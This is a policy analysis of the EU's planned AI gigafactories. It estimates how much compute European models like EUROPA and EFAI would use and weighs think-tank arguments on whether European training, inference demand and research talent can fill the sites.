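The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 together have the computing power of a little under 40,000 H100s. 2.5% of that is nearly 1,000 H100s for a year, enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The figure could be higher if new supercomputers count towards the total.

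That is roughly a fortieth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so EUROPA is further from the frontier than its parameter count suggests. A dense model with 500 billion parameters could train on only 4 trillion tokens with this much compute, less than half as many as Prelude. EuroHPC JU (2026) expected entrants to use a mixture-of-experts design instead, which activates only part of the model for each token. With 40 billion active parameters, EUROPA could train on about 50 trillion tokens.

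The table compares these projects, along with Domyn Edge, a small model that Domyn trained on Leonardo and released in October 2026. It uses the same 40% utilisation throughout.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 4 hours |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 4 hours |
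| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 2.5 hours |
| Domyn Edge | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 hours |
| OpenEuroLLM's next model | 32 billion | 10 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10^24 | 13 hours |
| EUROPA | about 500 billion | not announced | about 1.2 × 10^25 (from the prize) | 3.5 days |

The final training runs of the four finished models would together take about 12 hours on a full-size gigafactory. The experiments behind them would add more time, perhaps several times as much, but the total would still be only days.

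Domyn is the only developer in the table with a large machine of its own. In August 2026 it raised about $1.1 billion, 90% of it debt, to expand Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*). Colosseum's nearly 6,000 Grace Blackwell chips have the computing power of about 14,000 H100s. If Domyn used all of them for EUROPA, they could provide as much computing as the EU's entire prize in less than a month.

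Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said in June that EUROPA would be out within a year, as Marchandon reported in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, so it should be finished well before the first gigafactory opens. Domyn could train a successor at a gigafactory, but it has about $1 billion of debt to repay and so has the same reason as Mistral to fill its own machine first.

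## Does Europe have enough demand and talent to fill the gigafactories?

The seven gigafactories will have the computing power of at least 220,000 H100s when they open and 600,000 at full size. Training the four finished models from Europe's smaller developers would have taken one full-size site about 12 hours, so other work would have to fill nearly all of the capacity. The Commission expects that work to appear once the machines exist. Researchers at several think tanks doubt that it will, or that much of it will be European.

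People in this dispute use "demand" to mean different things. Customers may want to train models or only run them, and they may be European or American. A customer who wants computing power may still rent it from a neocloud if the gigafactory charges more.

### The case for building first

The compute needed to train a state-of-the-art model has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. European companies supply little of this compute. Kyosovska's *European AI gigafactories* cites figures from an Oxford team showing that American tech companies run 87 AI computing hubs worldwide, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

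Europe's training runs are small partly because compute is scarce and developers plan around the machines they can get. OpenEuroLLM was short of compute for its final models, and the EU's prize limits how much training EUROPA can do. Extrapolating from these runs will therefore underestimate what developers would do with more compute, which is probably the Commission's best argument.

A company that needs chips in 2027 will sign with whoever has them, and may sign for years, as the buyers of Mistral's European Compute Units did. If the EU waited for proof of demand before it started building the gigafactories, many customers would already have long contracts elsewhere.

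The Commission also values European control of the machines for its own sake. According to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the plan was about "sovereign compute" and that industry wants its data under European law, out of reach of other countries. A hospital or a defence ministry could reasonably pay extra for that protection.

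European ownership offers only partial protection, because most of the chips will come from Nvidia. It can keep an American cloud company from cutting off a service or handing over data, but the gigafactories would still depend on Nvidia to deliver the next generation of chips. Eighteen members of the European Parliament raised this dependence with the Commission, and Regnier declined to address it directly.

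Building first also means guessing what customers will need. Open Future points out that very large sites steer European AI towards work that needs sites of that size. In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) argue that the EU should fund ambitious research into alternatives to generative AI, and research on trustworthiness, rather than copy the American approach on a smaller scale. They also want it to invest in hardware other than GPUs.

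*The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026) reports a related worry, from a discussion among four experts in Amsterdam, that the chips will be out of date before the sites open. The tender reduces this risk, since a consortium can wait and buy whatever chips are best in 2028.

### What the 76 expressions of interest show

In 2025 the Commission asked who might want to build a gigafactory and received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, far more than it had expected. It later raised the number of planned sites to seven, which Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* links to the strong response.

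The response shows that many organisations would like to build and run a data centre with public support, but it is very weak evidence that anyone wants to use one. At EuroHPC's estimate of €4–5 billion each, 60 sites would cost €240–300 billion. With 100,000 H100 equivalents per site, they could together repeat Grok 4's training run every two and a half days, which is far more computing power than any estimate of European demand.

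Bidders also risked little by submitting proposals, because the round was informal and they could expect public money to cover about a third of the construction cost. Anda Bologa, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, asks who would turn down free government funding for chips and servers. The terms have since become less generous, because public funders now pay for computing time only after a site is ready. Ten countries have offered to host a site under the new terms.

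### Training: one large customer and many small ones

In the Bertelsmann Stiftung study with the think tank interface, Julia Hess and Felix Sieker mapped existing and planned sites with more than 30,000 GPUs in the United States and Europe and sorted them by user. Some labs, such as xAI, build their own clusters, while others, such as OpenAI, sign up as anchor customers. Operators rent the remaining clusters to many customers at once.

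Hess and Sieker concluded that only frontier labs have workloads big enough for a gigafactory's original purpose. By October 2025, developers worldwide had trained 36 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Five American labs trained 25 of them, and Mistral, the only EU developer to train any, trained two. Hess and Sieker therefore thought it unlikely that the EU could find a European anchor customer for each site, and recommended serving many smaller clients instead.

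Their own map gives some reason for optimism about that second model. Of its 47 entries, 21 are clusters with many tenants. One of these, the neocloud Nebius's cluster in Finland, has 60,000 H100 equivalents, more than any gigafactory needs when it opens. But the map does not identify the tenants, so some of them may be frontier labs too.

Since then, one potentially large user has appeared. On 2 December 2026, seven EU countries and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab. Participating countries plan to give it 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The table compares this compute with other European training, assuming the chips are as fast as an H100.

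| Work | Share of a year on 100,000 H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Prelude 9B, EuroLLM-22B, TildeOpen and Domyn Edge together | 0.1% |
| EUROPA, using its whole prize | 1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1–2% |
| EFAI's planned allocation | 11% |
| One training run on the scale of Grok 4 | 40% |

The first four rows add up to about 14% of one site. Experiments would increase the share, but even if the named models used five times as much compute in total as their final runs did, the sum would be a quarter of one site, or about 4% of all seven.

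The countries have promised EFAI "public computing infrastructure", which could mean today's supercomputers rather than gigafactories. But 100 million hours is more than a quarter of what EuroHPC's four largest machines can supply in a year, so there would be strong pressure to use gigafactories once they open. Five of the seven countries could also host gigafactories. At the illustrative price of €2 per hour, EFAI alone would use about half of the publicly purchased time across all seven sites in Phase 1.

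Private developers would have to pay for computing time, and many European companies that might like to train a frontier-scale model could not afford it. At €2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about €14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, but one on the scale of Grok 4 costs about €700 million. European start-ups received 12% of AI venture capital between 2023 and mid-2025, compared with 66% for American ones, according to Kyosovska.

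Anushka Mittal, one of the Amsterdam experts, doubted that many European start-ups have a "mature appetite" for developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. Her opinion isn't backed by survey data, but it fits the trend. Aleph Alpha gave up competing on such models in 2024, and most start-ups can now build on an open-weight model for free.

Heavy use of the AI factories would not prove that there is enough demand for the gigafactories, because researchers and small firms mostly get computing time there for free and might want less if they had to pay. Alexandru Voica of the British video company Synthesia told CEPA that commercial users of public supercomputers quickly "hit the ceiling" and go back to American clouds. If that is common, some demand has already moved to machines that are easier to use.

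### Inference: much larger, but not tied to a gigafactory

The official purpose of the gigafactories has widened beyond training. In April 2025 the Commission planned to use them to develop and train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters", though nobody was close to needing models that large. Training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^27 FLOP, or nearly five years on 100,000 H100 equivalents. A second document from April 2025 added deployment, and the January 2026 regulation covers everything up to "large-scale inference".

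In *A Critical Appraisal of the EU AI Compute Strategy*, Hess (2026) sees these changes as a sign that nobody agrees on what the gigafactories are for. A more charitable reading is that the Commission followed the market, as more of the world's AI chips go to running models when more people use AI. Techzine argues that plans centred on training are already out of date.

A gigafactory with 100,000 H100 equivalents could generate roughly 9 trillion tokens a day with Mistral Large 4, or about 20,000 for every person in the EU. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or about 10^11 FLOP for this model. The estimate assumes that the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, because chips usually run further below peak in inference than in training.

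Ordinary chatbot conversations would not use that much. AI agents might, since an agent working on a large program can use millions of tokens a day. A million people whose agents each used 9 million tokens a day would fill the site. Inference demand could therefore fill several gigafactories if European companies adopt agents widely, but very little of one if they do not.

This is why Bologa would start with adoption. In the figures she cites, 13% of European companies call AI core to their business, compared with 49% in the United States and 83% in China. Companies in different countries may define "core" differently, but even a much smaller gap would matter.

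However, more adoption would not by itself bring customers to a gigafactory. A German manufacturer that starts using AI can buy it from an American provider, which may run the model in Virginia or in its own European data centre. A gigafactory also does not have the main technical advantage for inference that it has for training, because an operator can spread inference over several smaller sites instead of putting tens of thousands of chips in one place.

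Some customers care where their requests run. Stanciuc reported that Mistral made regional endpoints generally available in August 2026, letting customers choose between Europe and the United States. The gigafactories would have to compete with Mistral for these customers.

The forecasts are less help than they look, because they count electricity and cover every kind of data centre:

- Goldman Sachs expects global data-centre electricity demand to rise by 165% between 2023 and the end of the decade. The bank has a commercial interest in the boom, since it works with companies that build and finance data centres.
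- Ademe, the French state's agency for ecological transition, estimates that French data centres could use 37 terawatt-hours a year by 2035, which is 3.7 times as much as now. Its job is to reduce energy use, so it has no obvious reason to talk up the industry.

Ademe's figure implies growth of about 27 terawatt-hours. AION, the French gigafactory bid, would use less than 2 terawatt-hours a year at its full 200 megawatts. If the forecast is right, AION would need only a small part of the growth in France to fill its capacity, but much of that growth may come from American cloud companies.

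### European customers or American ones

Open Future expects the hyperscalers to become important customers, because the tender allows them to be anchor customers and few others could commit to as much capacity. The Commission's impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, a separate EU proposal, found that the hyperscalers Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new European data-centre capacity, largely because their contracts give the operators a faster return.

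Microsoft's contract with Mistral supports Open Future's view. If Mistral, the most prominent European alternative to American AI, needed an American buyer to help finance its expansion, a gigafactory consortium without Mistral's models or reputation will probably need one too.

American customers can also leave. Techzine reports that OpenAI backed out of its Stargate UK project. A consortium that planned its site around a single foreign lab would be taking a large risk.

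European companies have made many promises but placed few orders. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) backs the gigafactories on behalf of more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs and asks EuroHPC to reserve capacity for European users. The Forum's members would benefit from such a rule, and the letter does not estimate how much computing time they would buy. Reserving capacity would make a site harder to finance if European customers were slow to arrive.

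The newest pledge came in early December 2026, when Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens promised in Paris to work together on AI. Their projects include AI models for vehicle design and safety simulations, which BMW, Siemens and Mistral will develop, and work by Airbus and Mistral on low-emission aircraft (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). These projects would need computing power for training and inference.

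The pledge is better evidence of demand for Mistral than for the gigafactories. None of the reported projects involves buying computing time at a gigafactory, and the only one that deals directly with computing capacity is a plan by Mistral and ASML to develop their own. The French presidency says the pledge could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035, but that forecast cannot be converted into GPU hours.

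### Competing with neoclouds on price

A European company that wants European computing power can rent it from providers other than the gigafactories. Bertelsmann Stiftung warns that neoclouds are often cheaper and that several, including Nebius and Nscale, are European. In March 2026, Hess still listed the benefits of a gigafactory over an EU-based neocloud as an open question.

The neoclouds also plan to expand. According to Hess and Sieker's map, one of them, Sesterce, had announced French sites for 2026 to 2028 with a total of 740,000 H100 equivalents, more than the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories. Companies often scale back or delay such plans. But if they build even half of what they have announced and demand is lower than expected, rental prices will fall just as the gigafactories open.

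Expensive electricity is a smaller handicap than critics suggest. CEPA puts European prices at up to three times the American level, and Kyosovska and Renda found that among the 13 AI factories announced before October 2025, only those in Sweden and Finland had prices comparable to those in the United States and China. On the assumptions used earlier for Mistral's chips, an H100 equivalent draws about 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling. That costs 14 cents an hour at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and would cost 5 cents at a third of that price. The difference is about 5% of a €2 hourly rental price, which hurts an operator with thin margins but would rarely decide where a customer goes, and European neoclouds face similar electricity prices.

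Financing probably matters more. Five years of public purchases should let a gigafactory borrow more cheaply than a neocloud can, although meeting the tender's conditions costs money. Verda and Nscale have joined the Nordic-Baltic bid, so they evidently think the public purchases could be worth meeting those conditions. If they win, their gigafactory will be a neocloud with a large public contract.

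Hess and Sieker advise the others to compete on service: help getting started, ready-made software and support for particular industries, such as carmaking in Germany. That seems sensible for attracting small firms, but a team that trains large models already has its own engineers and will mostly compare prices, network speed and delivery dates.

### Does compute attract researchers?

Filling a gigafactory with frontier training takes people who have run very large training jobs before, and there are few of them anywhere. Using the capacity for inference instead takes paying customers and competent engineers.

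The most widely quoted figures on AI talent come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and recorded where they had studied and where they worked. In 2022, 57% of the top researchers worked in the United States and 16% in the United Kingdom, France and Germany combined. These figures predate Mistral and the boom that followed ChatGPT, so they show where Europe started but are not a reliable guide to 2026. In October 2025, Bertelsmann Stiftung, drawing on interface's research on the AI workforce, wrote that Europe was still losing both its own graduates and the foreign students it had trained, particularly to the United States.

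The Commission hopes that compute will help reverse this. This is plausible because researchers who want to work on the largest models have to go where they can train them. But the European cases suggest that people and money come first. Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023, and the first racks of chips for its cloud business arrived two years later. China's experience also suggests that people come first. It had trained at least six models above 10^25 FLOP by October 2025 despite American restrictions on chip exports, and Hess and Sieker credit its strong base of researchers.

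Access to compute can still help people stay where they are. Tilde trained its model on LUMI in Finland without moving its team from Latvia. Using data on patents, publications and start-up investment, Kyosovska and Renda found that many AI factories are far from Europe's main AI hubs. This distance matters less because users can work remotely. Kyosovska also names seven places that have both an AI factory and a main AI hub, including Île-de-France, Stuttgart and Catalonia.

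Gigafactories mostly provide computing power, but researchers also need an employer. EFAI is meant to provide both. Its private founding partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group behind Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years. That is €160 million a year, about a sixth of Mistral's research and development budget for 2026. If EFAI spent half of that on staff, at €500,000 each to allow for high salaries and overheads, it could employ about 160 people.

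A team of that size could train a very large model if it included enough experienced people. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, more than a year before the first gigafactory is likely to open. Its early hiring will therefore give some idea of whether good salaries and guaranteed compute can attract researchers to Europe or bring them back.
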